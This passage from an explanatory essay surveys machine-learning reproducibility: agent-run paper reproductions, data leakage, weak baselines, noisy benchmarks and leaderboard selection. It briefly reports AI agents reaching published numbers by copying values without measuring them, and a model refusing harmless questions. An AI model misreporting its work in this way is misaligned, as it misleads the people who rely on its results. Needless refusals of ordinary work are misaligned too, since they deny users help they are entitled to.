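A published score counted as agreeing if it was within 1% of the average of the five new scores, or within about three of their standard deviations if that range was wider. This makes a result that varies a lot from run to run easier to match than a steady one. Still, the rates mostly reflect the papers themselves, because people checked the work and compared their setups with one another. The rates don't apply to the whole conference, because the team had already excluded papers without code.

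Wang and colleagues then tested AI agents on only the 1,029 results, from 387 experiments, that people had already matched. With the original code, four AI models succeeded 76.4% of the time on average, from 67.6% for Gemini 3.8 Flash to 89.2% for Opus 5. Because the success rate varied by 22 points between models on the same results, it mostly measures the agents rather than the papers. When the agents received repaired code, a working software setup and a written guide, the average rose to 92.6%.

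Agents can also produce the right number by an invalid method. In one round with the original code, an automated auditor rejected 173 of the 869 matching scores from Gemini. It checked for faults such as copying a value without measuring it or calculating the wrong statistic.

The results in *RECLAIM* (2026) also reflect the ability of agents more than the reliability of papers. Its best agent, running on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, reproduced 41% of papers that had released code, data and a trained model, 27% when it had to train the model first, and 12% when there was no code. The researchers had checked that the papers in the first group came with everything an agent needed, so the agent was probably responsible for most of the failures there. In *Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers*, Hans and Bilionis (2026) had an agent break each paper into separate target claims and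 record evidence for each one. It matched all 158 targets across 12 runs, but these covered only four papers, and repeated runs divided the same paper into different targets.

The largest effort was a public competition in July and August 2026. Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets, invited people to have their agents try to reproduce any ICML 2026 paper, and offered early entrants $20 each in computing credit (*Reproducing ICML 2026*, 2026). According to Abid's *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML*, 1,221 participants examined 2,226 papers. An automated judge accepted at least one claim as verified in 51% of the papers and all the claims in 12% (266 papers). At least one claim came out as false or contested in 23%.

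The 23% is not a reliable error rate, because different teams reached conflicting results on 242 papers and many of the inconclusive tests lacked files or ran on a reduced scale. The judge also saw only each team's record of its experiments. As one commenter on Hugging Face wrote, "the verdict field describes the logbook, not the paper." The organisers withdrew one claim that a result was false after discovering that the agent had compared running times in different units. But some of the errors were real, including a flawed theorem, and several authors have begun to correct their papers.

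A smaller project shows how much information from authors can change the apparent failure rate. For 36 accepted papers, Dong, Zhang and Zheng (2026), in *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference*, asked the authors what their code should reproduce, how closely, and what might prevent it. An agent then checked 133 tables and figures, and 48 of the checks succeeded. For 68 of the 85 that didn't, there was no reason to ask the authors for anything, for instance because the data were private or the full experiment took too long. The remaining 17 were 13% of all the checks. Blaming the authors for every unsuccessful check would have given a failure rate of 64%.

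Three of the successful checks also raised concerns, and human reviewers sent the authors 20 requests in all. The authors repaired their code, supplied missing files or explained what they had released. The reviewers closed every request, sometimes without anyone having confirmed that the full result could be reproduced.

### Why reruns fail

Missing settings are a common cause of failed replications. Researchers choose many of a model's settings by hand, such as the size of its training steps, and may leave some out of the paper. They may also forget to explain how they calculated a score. In one of the ReproBridge papers, the authors didn't say how to combine four measurements. An agent added them and got 60, but the published figure was their average, 15.

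Problems with the data prevented reproduction more often than missing settings did. Raff succeeded more often when authors listed their settings, but Gundersen and colleagues still reproduced about two thirds of the papers that left some out. They reproduced none of the five papers whose dataset didn't match the version online, and none of the four whose authors didn't explain how they had divided the data for training and testing.

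Software changes as well. A program relies on dozens of other people's packages, and a newer version of one may not work with the rest. One agent in the ReproBridge tests could not install image software compatible with its graphics chips. Once it had a list of versions that worked together, it reproduced all six results without changing the authors' code. Authors may also have changed their own code since the paper. Of 177 authors who answered Collberg and Proebsting's question about which version was public, 83.1% said it was the one they had used for the paper, and 4.5% could no longer provide that version.

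Hardware can prevent a rerun if the experiment needs more computing power than anyone outside a large company can afford. It can also change the results, because small differences in rounding can grow over many training steps. In the ReproBridge tests, agents did worse with the repaired code than with the original in 136 cases. One paper accounted for 50 of them, partly because its results were sensitive to hardware.

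The random seed affects results even on the same machine. In ReproBridge, 328 of the 1,029 matched results varied by more than 10% of the published score across the five attempts. But a paper that leaves out the seed can still be reproduced. Gundersen and colleagues at least partly reproduced all four papers in which they noted a missing seed, because they accepted a different score if it led to the same conclusion.

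The most worrying cause is code that doesn't match the paper's description. One ReproBridge paper gave a step size of 0.0001, while the released code used 0.001. An automated search of the 36 papers found 238 such contradictions between paper and code, affecting 669 of the selected results. Nobody has checked all of these by hand, and many may hardly change the scores. But if the published number came from the code, a reader who follows the paper tests a different method.

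### What a rerun can confirm

Rerunning a paper's code tests how well the work was recorded. If the rerun succeeds, the authors kept what they used, and it produces roughly the number they published. Neither success nor failure settles whether the paper's claim is true, since a rerun repeats any error in the design and may fail only because a file has disappeared.

In another ReproBridge paper, the program that loaded the test pictures gave all 10,000 of them the same label. An agent running that code measured an error score of 8.898, compared with the published 2.303. Once the mistake was fixed, the agent got 2.288, so the mistake was probably only in the released version. If the paper's own experiments had used the faulty program, the paper would have reported 8.898, and anyone who ran the code would have reproduced that wrong score.

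## Data leakage and weak baselines

Data leakage and weak baselines are design errors that a rerun repeats. In data leakage, information from the test set, or information that nobody would have in real use, reaches the model and inflates its score. With a weak baseline, the new method's score may be correct, but the researchers have compared it with something that was easy to beat.

### How the answers leak

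*Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) sorts leaks into eight kinds. The crudest is to have no test set and score the model on its training data. Researchers who do keep a test set can still let it influence the training. For example, they may use the full dataset to fill in missing values or pick the most useful inputs (called features), and only then split off the test set.

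Duplicates cause a similar problem. If the cat-and-dog collection contains the same photograph twice, one copy may end up in the training set and the other in the test set, and the model only has to recognise it. The copies needn't be exact. One study aimed to predict gene mutations in new patients from images of their tissue, but its training and test sets contained images of the same patients. EEG studies can have the same problem when recordings from one person or session are in both sets.

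A model can also learn from information it would not have in practice. One study predicted high blood pressure using each patient's medicines, including drugs for high blood pressure. A forecasting model has the same advantage if some of its training data are more recent than the test data.

Finally, the test cases may differ from the ones the claim is about. A study of autism diagnosis left out the borderline cases, which are often the hardest to diagnose. Earlier writers didn't count this kind of sampling bias as leakage. Kapoor and Narayanan do, because it also produces a score that the model won't reach in real use.

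### A model that predicts random labels

*The Elements of Statistical Learning*, a standard textbook by Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman, shows how far a leak can distort a result. Its example has 50 samples in two equal groups, with 5,000 features per sample. The features are random numbers unrelated to the group labels, so any model will be wrong about half the time on new samples.

The researcher first measures how strongly each feature correlates with the labels across all 50 samples, and keeps the 100 strongest. The true correlations are all zero, but with so few samples the measured values vary by chance, with a standard deviation of 1/√49, or about 0.14. The top 100 of the 5,000 features will therefore all have correlations of roughly 0.33 or more, positive or negative.

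The researcher then tests a model by cross-validation, a common method when there are too few samples to set many aside. They might divide the samples into five groups of ten, train on four groups, test on the fifth, and repeat this until every group has been the test set. The model can be very simple, such as one that gives each test sample the label of the training sample it most resembles on the 100 chosen features. The average error is about 3%.

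Each round of testing is unfair because the ten samples used to test the model had already helped to choose the features, even though the model never trains on them. A feature got into the top 100 because it happened to correlate with the labels across all 50 samples, including those ten. For a typical chosen feature, the averages of the two groups differ by about three quarters of a standard deviation. One such feature would predict the labels poorly, but a hundred of them together separate the groups almost completely.

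The remedy is to select the features again in every round, using only the 40 training samples. The new top 100 will correlate with those 40 labels by chance, but they have no relation to the other ten labels, so the error returns to about 50%.

Anyone who reran the faulty analysis would get 3% again. A second team could collect 50 new samples, follow the same procedure and also get about 3%, which would look like a successful replication. Testing the finished model on samples that played no part in choosing the features would expose the mistake. So would the control experiment with shuffled labels, as long as it repeats every step, including the choice of features.

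Researchers make this mistake with real data, especially in genetics, where datasets have many measurements but few patients. *K-fold cross-validation*, a set of Stanford University course notes, describes an example in which someone picks the 20 most significant of 1,000 gene measurements from 200 people before cross-validating.

### Counting the affected papers

Kapoor and Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, looked for leaks by collecting reviews in which specialists had already found errors in their own fields. In 2023 they had 22 such reviews, covering 294 affected papers in 17 fields. Their latest list, published in *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* and dated May 2024, has 41 reviews and 648 affected papers in 30 fields. López-Moreno and colleagues were still citing the figure in 2026.

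The 648 is a count of known cases and can't be turned into a failure rate, because about half of the reviews don't state how many papers they covered. In the 20 that do, 560 of 1,014 papers (55%) were affected, but this is not an estimate for machine learning in science as a whole. One review of legal research supplies 156 of the 560. The affected share ranges from 15% of 122 neuroimaging papers to all 17 papers in a review of satellite imaging. Kapoor and Narayanan were also looking for reviews that documented errors, so a review that found none would not be on their list.

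Other biases make the count too low. Most reviewers read only the papers, though many leaks are hard to spot without the code, and most fields have never had a review. In *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle*, Kapoor and Narayanan call the total a vast underestimate. Most of the fields listed are medical, which they suspect is because medical researchers check each other's work more carefully. The rise from 294 to 648 isn't evidence of decline, since the number of reviews also nearly doubled.

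The count also doesn't measure how much each leak changed the results. Some leaks add a point or two to a score, while others produce the whole result. The only way to find out is to fix the analysis and rerun it.

### Predicting civil wars

Kapoor and Narayanan did this for research on civil wars. Political scientists had long used logistic regression, mainly to explain past wars. It is a simple formula that turns a weighted sum of factors, such as poverty and national income, into a probability. More recently, some had switched to complex models, such as random forests, which combine the outputs of many decision trees, and reported nearly perfect predictions.

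Kapoor and Narayanan found 124 papers in a search and kept the 12 that tried to predict civil war, tested their models on separate data, and shared all their code and data. They found errors in four, the only four that claimed complex models were better than logistic regression. All four had appeared in leading journals.

Three of the leaks involved missing data, which are common in statistics about poor or war-torn countries. Researchers often use a program to fill in the gaps from the other entries. David Muchlinski and his colleagues ran such a program on the training and test data together, so information passed between the two. Two later papers, one by Michael Colaresi and Zuhaib Mahmood and the other by Yu Wang, incorrectly reused a dataset whose gaps had already been filled in. The fourth paper, by Aaron Kaufman and colleagues, had a different leak, because some of its inputs were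 stand-ins for the outcome.

Kapoor and Narayanan corrected each analysis and compared the models again using the AUC, the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen case in which war broke out than to one in which it didn't. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. In Wang's paper, the complex model's lead over logistic regression shrank from 0.14 to 0.01. In the other three papers, the complex models did no better than logistic regression, even though nobody had designed the logistic regression models to make good predictions.

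The leaks had helped both kinds of model, but they helped the complex ones more, because complex models are better at picking up faint patterns, including false ones. A leak can therefore make the worse model look better. This makes leaks more damaging than the harder photographs in the new ImageNet test, which lowered every model's score by a similar amount.

Open code helped Kapoor and Narayanan find these errors, which they could not have found by reading the papers. But the code had been available to everyone, and at least two other teams had built on the faulty data without noticing. *Introducing the REFORMS checklist for ML-based science* reports a similar case in medicine, where a cancer paper published in Nature in 2020 had gathered more than 600 citations before anyone found data leakage in it in 2023.

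The civil-war papers had weaknesses besides leakage. Nine of the 12 gave no measure of uncertainty when they compared models. One of them reported an AUC of 0.85 on test data that contained only 11 outbreaks of war. Kapoor and Narayanan calculated a 95% interval of 0.66 to 0.95 for that score, and found that the model was not significantly better than the models it was compared with.

### Faster than a slow method

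Weak baselines are easiest to see when machine learning is applied to physics. Engineers and physicists describe the flow of air, water or plasma with partial differential equations, which relate speed and pressure to how they change in space and time. These equations can rarely be solved exactly, so a program called a solver divides the space into small cells and approximates the flow step by step. Solvers can be slow, so many researchers have trained neural networks to produce the answer faster.

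McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, looked for every paper of this kind up to April 2023 that compared a model's speed with a standard solver's. Of the 82 they found, 76 claimed that machine learning was faster. They then applied two tests of fairness to each claim.

The first is that the two methods must be compared at equal accuracy or equal running time. Any solver can run faster if it is allowed to be less accurate. Halving the number of cells in each direction of a 64 × 64 grid leaves a quarter as many cells, and the solver can usually take time steps twice as long, so the run needs about an eighth of the computation. Three halvings give an 8 × 8 grid and about 1/512 of the computation. If a neural network is only as accurate as the 8 × 8 run but is timed against the 64 × 64 run, its reported speedup includes a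 factor of about 512 that the old solver could have matched by using bigger cells.

The second test is whether the standard method is a good one for the equation, since some solvers are orders of magnitude slower than others. One paper used a two-dimensional program as the baseline for a one-dimensional problem. Three others reported the comparison with a weaker baseline in the abstract and the comparison with a stronger one only in the results or the appendix.

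By these tests, 60 of the 76 papers (79%) used a weak baseline, 14 used a fair one, and two were doubtful. The papers with fair baselines tended to report smaller gains. Even the two most cited papers, each with over 900 citations, failed the test of equal accuracy.

These verdicts are the judgement of two physicists, though they gave papers the benefit of the doubt when unsure. To support their verdicts, they repeated ten of the comparisons with stronger baselines, and the standard method won seven. The table shows five of the ten.

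| Problem | Published speed of the machine-learning method | Speed against a stronger baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Two-dimensional fluid flow (most cited paper) | 1,000 times faster | 7 times faster |
| A substance carried along by a flow | 24 times faster | 10 times slower |
| Burgers' equation, a simple model of shock waves | 1,000 times faster | 10 times slower |
| Burgers' equation (another paper) | 22 to 75 times faster | 4 to 10 times slower |
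| Poisson's equation, often used to find the pressure in a fluid | 12 times faster | 35 to 500 times slower |

The ten were mostly well-known papers on simple one- and two-dimensional problems, so seven in ten is not an estimate for the whole field. Machine learning kept an advantage in the other three, including the paper in the first row. But a claim of "1,000 times faster" that shrinks to 7 was a poor guide for choosing a method. Rerunning the original code would have confirmed the 1,000, because both original timings may well have been accurate.

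### The failures that nobody mentions

Only four of the 82 papers reported that machine learning had performed worse than the standard solver. McGreivy and Hakim suspected that researchers were leaving out failures, which is hard to show when the failures are unpublished. They tested this using papers on physics-informed neural networks, or PINNs, which learn a solution by trying to satisfy the equation directly. Specialists know that PINNs are much slower than standard solvers at ordinary problems of this kind, so researchers who write about PINNs already have a negative result they could report.

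McGreivy and Hakim compared the 76 papers that claimed to outperform standard methods with a random sample of 60 papers on physics-informed neural networks (PINNs) for fluid problems. In the abstract, 80% of the 76 papers mentioned speed or computational demands relative to standard methods, compared with 8% of the PINN papers. Only 12% of the PINN papers mentioned this anywhere.

This is good evidence that researchers report speed mainly when the results are favorable. It is weaker evidence that they conceal unfavorable results, because someone who works on PINNs may care more about other uses, such as inferring an unknown property of a fluid from measurements, and see no reason to time a method that everyone knows is slow. McGreivy and Hakim accept that their evidence doesn't prove reporting bias, although they couldn't think of another explanation for the pattern. They also sampled abstracts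 from the wider literature on solving such equations with machine learning. Of the 232 that mentioned experimental results, 220 gave only positive results, 12 gave both positive and negative results, and none gave only negative results.

In *I got fooled by AI-for-science hype*, McGreivy describes trying AI in his own plasma physics research and being disappointed. That may have made him a stricter judge, but others can check the ten comparisons he repeated. The review doesn't cover weather, climate or solid materials, so we can't tell from it whether the same problem exists there.

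### Materials that may not have been new

A similar dispute arose over materials made with AI. In November 2023 a team at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory reported that A-Lab, a laboratory run by robots and AI, had made 41 new compounds in 17 days. Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) concluded in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* that none was new. They argued that the software had misread many of the X-ray patterns, and that about two thirds of the successes were probably known compounds. In these compounds, atoms of different elements share certain positions at random, whereas the prediction had given each element its own positions. The Berkeley team had judged novelty partly by a database that leaves out such disordered compounds, which is much like comparing against a weak baseline.

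Gerbrand Ceder, one of the team's leaders, replied that the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could do, not to match the best human analysis, as Chemistry World (2024) reports. The team later went through the X-ray patterns by hand. Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues' *Author Correction* confirms 36 of 40 reported successes and calls four inconclusive. It also gives up the claim that made the paper famous, explaining that "new" had meant new to the prediction platform and not necessarily to science, and removes a compound that had been in the training data by mistake.

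Cheetham and Seshadri (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?*, raised related doubts about 2.2 million crystal structures that Google DeepMind had predicted. They drew ten at random from the nearly 385,000 that DeepMind rated most stable, and found that every one had a close relative among known compounds. Ten is a small sample, but they also found over 18,000 entries that are unlikely to become useful materials because they contain scarce radioactive elements such as actinium.

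### Whose mistakes are these?

A machine-learning researcher could reply that political scientists, doctors and chemists made most of these errors, and that the methods literature shouldn't be blamed when people misuse its tools. Kapoor and Narayanan partly agree. Their survey leaves out research on machine-learning methods, which they think is better protected from such errors by shared benchmarks and by competitions with hidden test data. A scientist working alone with one dataset can see all of it while building the model.

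That is a fair defence against the crudest leaks, but it doesn't show that methods papers are free of leakage. The survey didn't look at them, and test questions can leak into language models' training data. The survey does include computer science. A review of computer security found leakage or related pitfalls in 22 of 30 papers, and one of software engineering found leakage in 11 of 58. Researchers in both fields mostly apply machine learning instead of inventing it, but a poor understanding of computers can't easily explain their errors. Narayanan says he has made such errors several times in his own applied work and expects to do so again.

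The defence is much weaker for baselines. In the fluid papers, machine-learning researchers were often the outsiders, and McGreivy and Hakim blame some of the poor choices of solver on these researchers' lack of expertise in physics. They also blame specialists in numerical methods, who seldom publish comparisons that a newcomer could use. Even experts find it hard to predict which solver will be fastest. But it doesn't take years of training in fluid mechanics to see that two methods should be equally accurate when their speeds are compared.

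The problem also occurs within machine learning itself. The 2019 study that could reproduce only 7 of 18 recommendation methods from leading conferences also compared those seven with simple rules of thumb. López-Moreno and colleagues report that the simple rules could outperform six of them. These methods had been reproduced successfully, and machine-learning researchers had chosen the baselines themselves.

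## Small gains, noisy benchmarks and selective reporting

A new method can beat an old one by luck, even with a fair baseline and no leakage. Many machine-learning papers claim gains of only a point or two. Whether such a gain reflects a real improvement depends on how many questions the test contains, how many times the researchers ran it, and how many other results they left out.

### Thirty questions and ten methods

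Suppose a language model can solve half of all problems of a certain kind, and it takes a test with 30 of them. The standard error of its score, which measures how far chance typically moves the score from the true rate, is

√(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the true rate and n the number of questions. Here it is √(0.25/30), or about 9 percentage points. The model will score 40% or less, or 60% or more, about a third of the time.

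Suppose a researcher tests ten equally good new methods and publishes the one that scores highest. The highest of ten random draws from a bell curve lies on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner will score about 64%, or 14 points above the average. Anyone who tests it on fresh questions should expect 50%. A reader who sees only the winning score can't correct for this.

A large test set almost removes the problem. For a score of 80% on 50,000 images, the standard error is about 0.2 points, and the best of ten equally good methods would beat their average by only 0.3 points. This is one reason the ranking of image models changed so little when they were tested on new photographs.

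The 14-point figure assumes that the ten methods succeed and fail independently. If they all answer the same 30 questions and tend to get the same ones right, their scores will be closer together. In the extreme case, a model that always solves the same 15 questions and never solves the other 15 will score exactly 50% every time.

### Seeds, computers and small mathematics tests

Researchers in reinforcement learning met this problem before the rise of language models. After Henderson and colleagues' 2018 results on random seeds, some researchers argued that comparing reinforcement-learning methods reliably would need more computing power than anyone could afford. In late 2024 and early 2025, OpenAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek released models trained with reinforcement learning to reason better. Many smaller groups tried to do the same with small open models, and often measured their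 progress on a 30-question school mathematics exam.

Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, checked how much of that progress was real. The original papers had reported scores averaged over anywhere from 1 to 64 runs. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so changing the random seed can change its answer to the same question. When the team ran nine models with 20 seeds each, scores on the 2024 AIME exam varied by up to 15 points between seeds. Moving one model between five computer clusters changed its score by up to 8 points, even when averaged over several seeds. Changing the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses words, could affect scores as much as changing the seed.

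The team then retested published models with the same software and hardware, using ten seeds for each AIME exam. The table gives some of the average scores, with the standard deviation across runs.

| Model | Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill 1.5B | Starting point for the next three | 28.7% ± 4.8 | 22.3% ± 5.2 |
| Open-RS1 | Reinforcement learning | 28.9% ± 6.0 | 21.3% ± 4.2 |
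| FastCuRL | Reinforcement learning | 36.3% ± 4.3 | 27.0% ± 3.7 |
| DeepScaleR | Reinforcement learning | 37.0% ± 6.6 | 30.3% ± 4.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | Starting point for the next one | 12.3% ± 3.2 | 7.3% ± 3.4 |
| OpenThinker 7B | Worked solutions from a larger model | 30.5% ± 6.2 | 26.0% ± 4.4 |

The developers of the Open-RS models reported gains of 10 to 15%, but Hochlehnert and colleagues found no significant improvement. Among the models built on R1-Distill 1.5B, they considered only DeepScaleR clearly better on a range of tests. Reinforcement learning helped more when a model had not already learned from a stronger model's reasoning, but even then it usually helped less than ordinary instruction training. Models such as OpenThinker, which were trained on worked solutions from larger models, improved a great deal and kept most of the gain on the 2025 exam.

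For the first row's score of 28.7%, the formula predicts a standard error of 8.3 points. The runs varied by only 4.8 points because they all used the same questions, and the model was consistently right on some and consistently wrong on others. With that spread, the best of ten runs would beat their average by about 7 points instead of 13. Even 7 points is nearly as much as FastCuRL and DeepScaleR gained on the 2024 exam.

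Averaging ten runs reduces the uncertainty from 4.8 points to about 1.5, but the average still depends on which 30 questions are in the exam. The 2025 exam is a useful check because its questions are different.

Hochlehnert and colleagues were a little too skeptical of some models' gains. FastCuRL gained 4.7 points on the new exam, about 2.3 standard errors if we count only the variation between runs, so some of its improvement is probably real. They treated it as largely overfitting to the older exam. A chart at the start of their paper also compares the new models' average scores with the spread of R1-Distill's single runs. Averages vary much less than single runs, so the chart makes real gains look like noise.

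### Learning from random rewards

In 2025, Shao and colleagues found that some models improved through reinforcement learning even when the rewards were random. Normally, in this kind of training, a model tries a problem several times and gets a reward for each correct answer, which makes it more likely to answer that way again. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty rewards, reports that the accuracy of one of these models, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, on the 500-problem test MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points with random rewards and by 29.1 points with correct ones. The standard error on such a test is only about 2 points, so luck can't explain the gain from random rewards.

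The gains depended on the model and the test. Llama and OLMo2, which don't come from Qwen's developer, improved little or got worse. Even Qwen's gains largely disappeared on AIME 2025, a test released after the model.

One explanation is that Qwen's training data included the test problems. Other researchers showed models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and asked for the rest. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reconstructed 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B, so it had very likely been trained on many of them. On a new benchmark that could not have been in the training data, only correct rewards produced stable gains. Random rewards may therefore have helped Qwen recall answers without teaching it any mathematics.

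*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) supports this explanation by tracing how the training changes the model internally. But it counts a question as leaked if the model answered it incorrectly before training and correctly afterwards, which assumes part of what needs proving.

Another explanation is that the training algorithm may strengthen habits the model already has, such as working through a problem in code, and these may happen to lead to correct answers. Or a strong model may be harmed less by random rewards because more of the answers they reinforce are good. In *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), two saved versions of the same OLMo-2 model, one with slightly more training than the other, were trained on exactly the same answers with the same random rewards. The results still differed, so the quality of the rewarded answers can't be the whole explanation.

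Whichever explanation is right, a team that tested a new kind of reward only on Qwen and MATH-500 could have reported a 20-point gain from a reward that taught the model nothing. Other teams could have replicated the gain with new seeds. They would have needed a control with random rewards, a different model or a newer test to expose the problem.

### Private tests on a public leaderboard

Companies can also choose their best result from many attempts, and the best-documented dispute about this concerns Chatbot Arena. On this website, which opened in 2023, a visitor types a request, sees answers from two anonymous models, and votes for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that estimates skill from wins and losses. On the site's scale,

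chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((B's score − A's score)/400))

so a lead of 17 points corresponds to winning about 52% of the time, and a lead of 100 points to 64%.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, examined data on 2 million of these contests, involving 243 models. They found that some companies had privately tested several unreleased versions of a model and published only the score of the one they chose. Meta tested 27 versions shortly before it released Llama 4. Most of the research team worked for Cohere, whose own models compete on the site, as the paper acknowledges.

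The two sides disagree about how much private testing helps. In a simulation by Singh and colleagues, it raised the best score substantially, but their paper inconsistently gives the gain as about 100 points for 10 versions and about 50 points for 20. LMArena, which operates the site, replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the simulation used an arbitrary spread of scores. Its own analysis put the boost at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes.

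LMArena's figure is plausible if the versions are equally good. With 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, the standard error of a score is about 6 points. The best of 50 identical models would then score about 14 points above their average.

But companies usually test versions that differ in quality. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note that sides with LMArena, argues that choosing the best of these is no problem, because a benchmark is supposed to help people find good models. That is fair if voters' preferences are a good guide to quality. Singh and colleagues suspected that companies were learning to please Arena voters in particular. When Singh's team raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from 0 to 70%, its win rate on a related test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. LMArena objected that this test uses 500 fixed questions and a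 language model as the judge, so the result may not apply to human votes.

Singh and colleagues also submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model under different names. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. LMArena replied that the error ranges overlapped, which is true because the gap is only about one standard error. But this means chance alone can move a model several places, and readers can't tell that from the ranks.

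LMArena denied favouring large companies and said that any developer could test as many versions as the site had room for. It promised to state this rule explicitly and, if a developer had tested more than ten versions at once, to mark the score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in. Collecting new votes is a good way to correct a score inflated by luck, just as collecting new collision data is a good way for physicists to check whether a bump is real.

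Singh and colleagues had also asked LMArena to publish the scores of withdrawn versions, but it kept its policy of publishing results only for publicly available models. The programmer Simon Willison had already complained that LMArena's first reply avoided this issue. Without the withdrawn versions' scores, outsiders can't tell whether a company's success came from one good idea or dozens of attempts.

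### How few benchmarks report uncertainty

Most benchmark papers don't give readers the information they need to judge such differences. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) reviewed 445 papers that introduced benchmarks for language models, and only 16.0% of them used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The 445 came from a search of 46,114 papers from six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. A language model did the first screening, and 29 experts read the papers that remained.

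The figure covers papers that introduce benchmarks, so the rate among papers that use them to promote a new method could be higher or lower. A formal test also isn't needed when the benchmark is very large and the differences are big. Even so, particle physics is much stricter, since a team there can't claim a discovery without satisfying the five-sigma rule.

Bean and colleagues also found problems that error bars would not fix. Only about half of the papers gave any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to. Many reused easily obtained questions, including school exams. An exam for pupils without calculators, for instance, uses numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a model's score on it is little evidence of how the model handles awkward numbers.

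### One model, two scores

The software that connects a model to a test can affect its score far more than the random seed. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games without instructions, so a model has to work out the rules and then win in few moves. In November 2026 the organisation behind it, ARC Prize, listed a score of 100% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, points out that the model needed a special test setup to reach that score.

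ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard setup and 99.9% with one adapted to OpenAI's models. In the standard setup, a model keeps only the notes it writes for itself. The adapted setup also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses the history when it grows too long.

OpenAI had complained about the standard setup in July. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games with the official software and 38.3% once it could keep its reasoning and condense its history. OpenAI had an interest in the higher score, but ARC Prize later found an even larger effect and now publishes both kinds of score. Headlines can still mislead. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticised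 OpenAI for basing a sweeping announcement on the 99.9% figure.

Both scores are valid, because the standard setup compares models under equal conditions and the adapted one measures what customers can get from a model with its maker's own tools. But a reader who doesn't know which setup produced a score can easily rank two models in the wrong order. For example, ARC Prize lists Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%, slightly below GPT-6 Astra's score on the adapted setup and far above Astra's score on the standard one.

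### Right once or right every time

A benchmark score usually gives the chance that a model answers correctly on a single try. Someone who wants to automate a task needs to know how often the model will be right on every one of several tries. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) measured both. Its benchmark has 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. The questions come in 136 groups of four close variants, and each of 18 models answered every question six times.

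The researchers calculated the chance that four of the six answers, picked at random, would all be correct. A model that gets a question right five times out of six scores 83% for a single try but 33% for consistency, because only 5 of the 15 possible sets of four leave out the wrong answer. To pass a whole group, a model must be right four times on each of the four variants, or 16 times in all.

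The five most consistent models scored between 96% and 98% on a single try, with overlapping error ranges. When 16 correct answers were required, they averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% for Gemini 4 Carbon to 92.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra. Claude Opus 5.5 trailed Astra by 6.6 points on a single try and by 29.4 points on consistency, though about 4 points of the consistency gap came from refusals to answer harmless questions.

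Some loss is inevitable when a model has to succeed 16 times. If Astra's mistakes had been spread evenly and at random, its score would have fallen from 97.8% to about 70%. It did much better because most of its mistakes fell on a few questions. Averaged over the models, about half of the lost consistency came from questions a model always got wrong, and the other half from questions it got right only some of the time.

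These rates don't apply to everyday use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong. Individual volunteers answered one question from each group and were right 90.8% of the time, less often than the best models. Nobody tested whether they could be right 16 times. The experiment is therefore better evidence about what ordinary scores leave out than about whether people are more reliable than models.

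### The parallel with psychology

Psychologists began to talk of a replication crisis partly because they realised how much freedom they had in analysing their data. In *The worst of both worlds*, Hullman, Kapoor and colleagues (2022) compared psychologists' errors with those of machine-learning researchers and found that flexible choices can inflate results in both fields.

A psychologist typically has a small sample, a noisy measurement and a theory that predicts only the direction of an effect. They may decide which outliers to drop, or which of several outcomes to report, after seeing how each choice affects the result. Five yes-or-no decisions give 32 possible analyses. If there were no real effect and the analyses were independent, the chance that at least one would be significant at the 0.05 level would be about 80%. In practice the analyses overlap a good deal, so the chance is lower,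 but still well above 5%. The psychologist may not feel they did anything wrong, because they ran only a few of the analyses and each choice seemed reasonable.

Machine-learning researchers more often make their choices while building and tuning a model. They adjust settings until the score improves, which some jokingly call "graduate student descent", and may not report how many settings they tried. They can also make the task easier by filtering the data, for example by removing awkward sentences from a translation test. This produces a higher benchmark score instead of a significant effect, but in both fields readers see only the attempts that worked.

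Hullman and colleagues also argue that researchers in psychology and machine learning tend to claim too much. Psychologists have drawn conclusions about people in general from a few students, and machine-learning researchers about a whole task from one dataset. Big datasets partly protected machine-learning researchers from psychology's small-sample errors, though not from biased data or wrong labels. Researchers lost much of that protection when they began to judge language models on 30 questions.

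Hullman and colleagues were somewhat more hopeful about machine learning, because its researchers already try to build models that work on new data and could invent better methods for handling these errors. They thought this less likely in social psychology.

### Which claims survive

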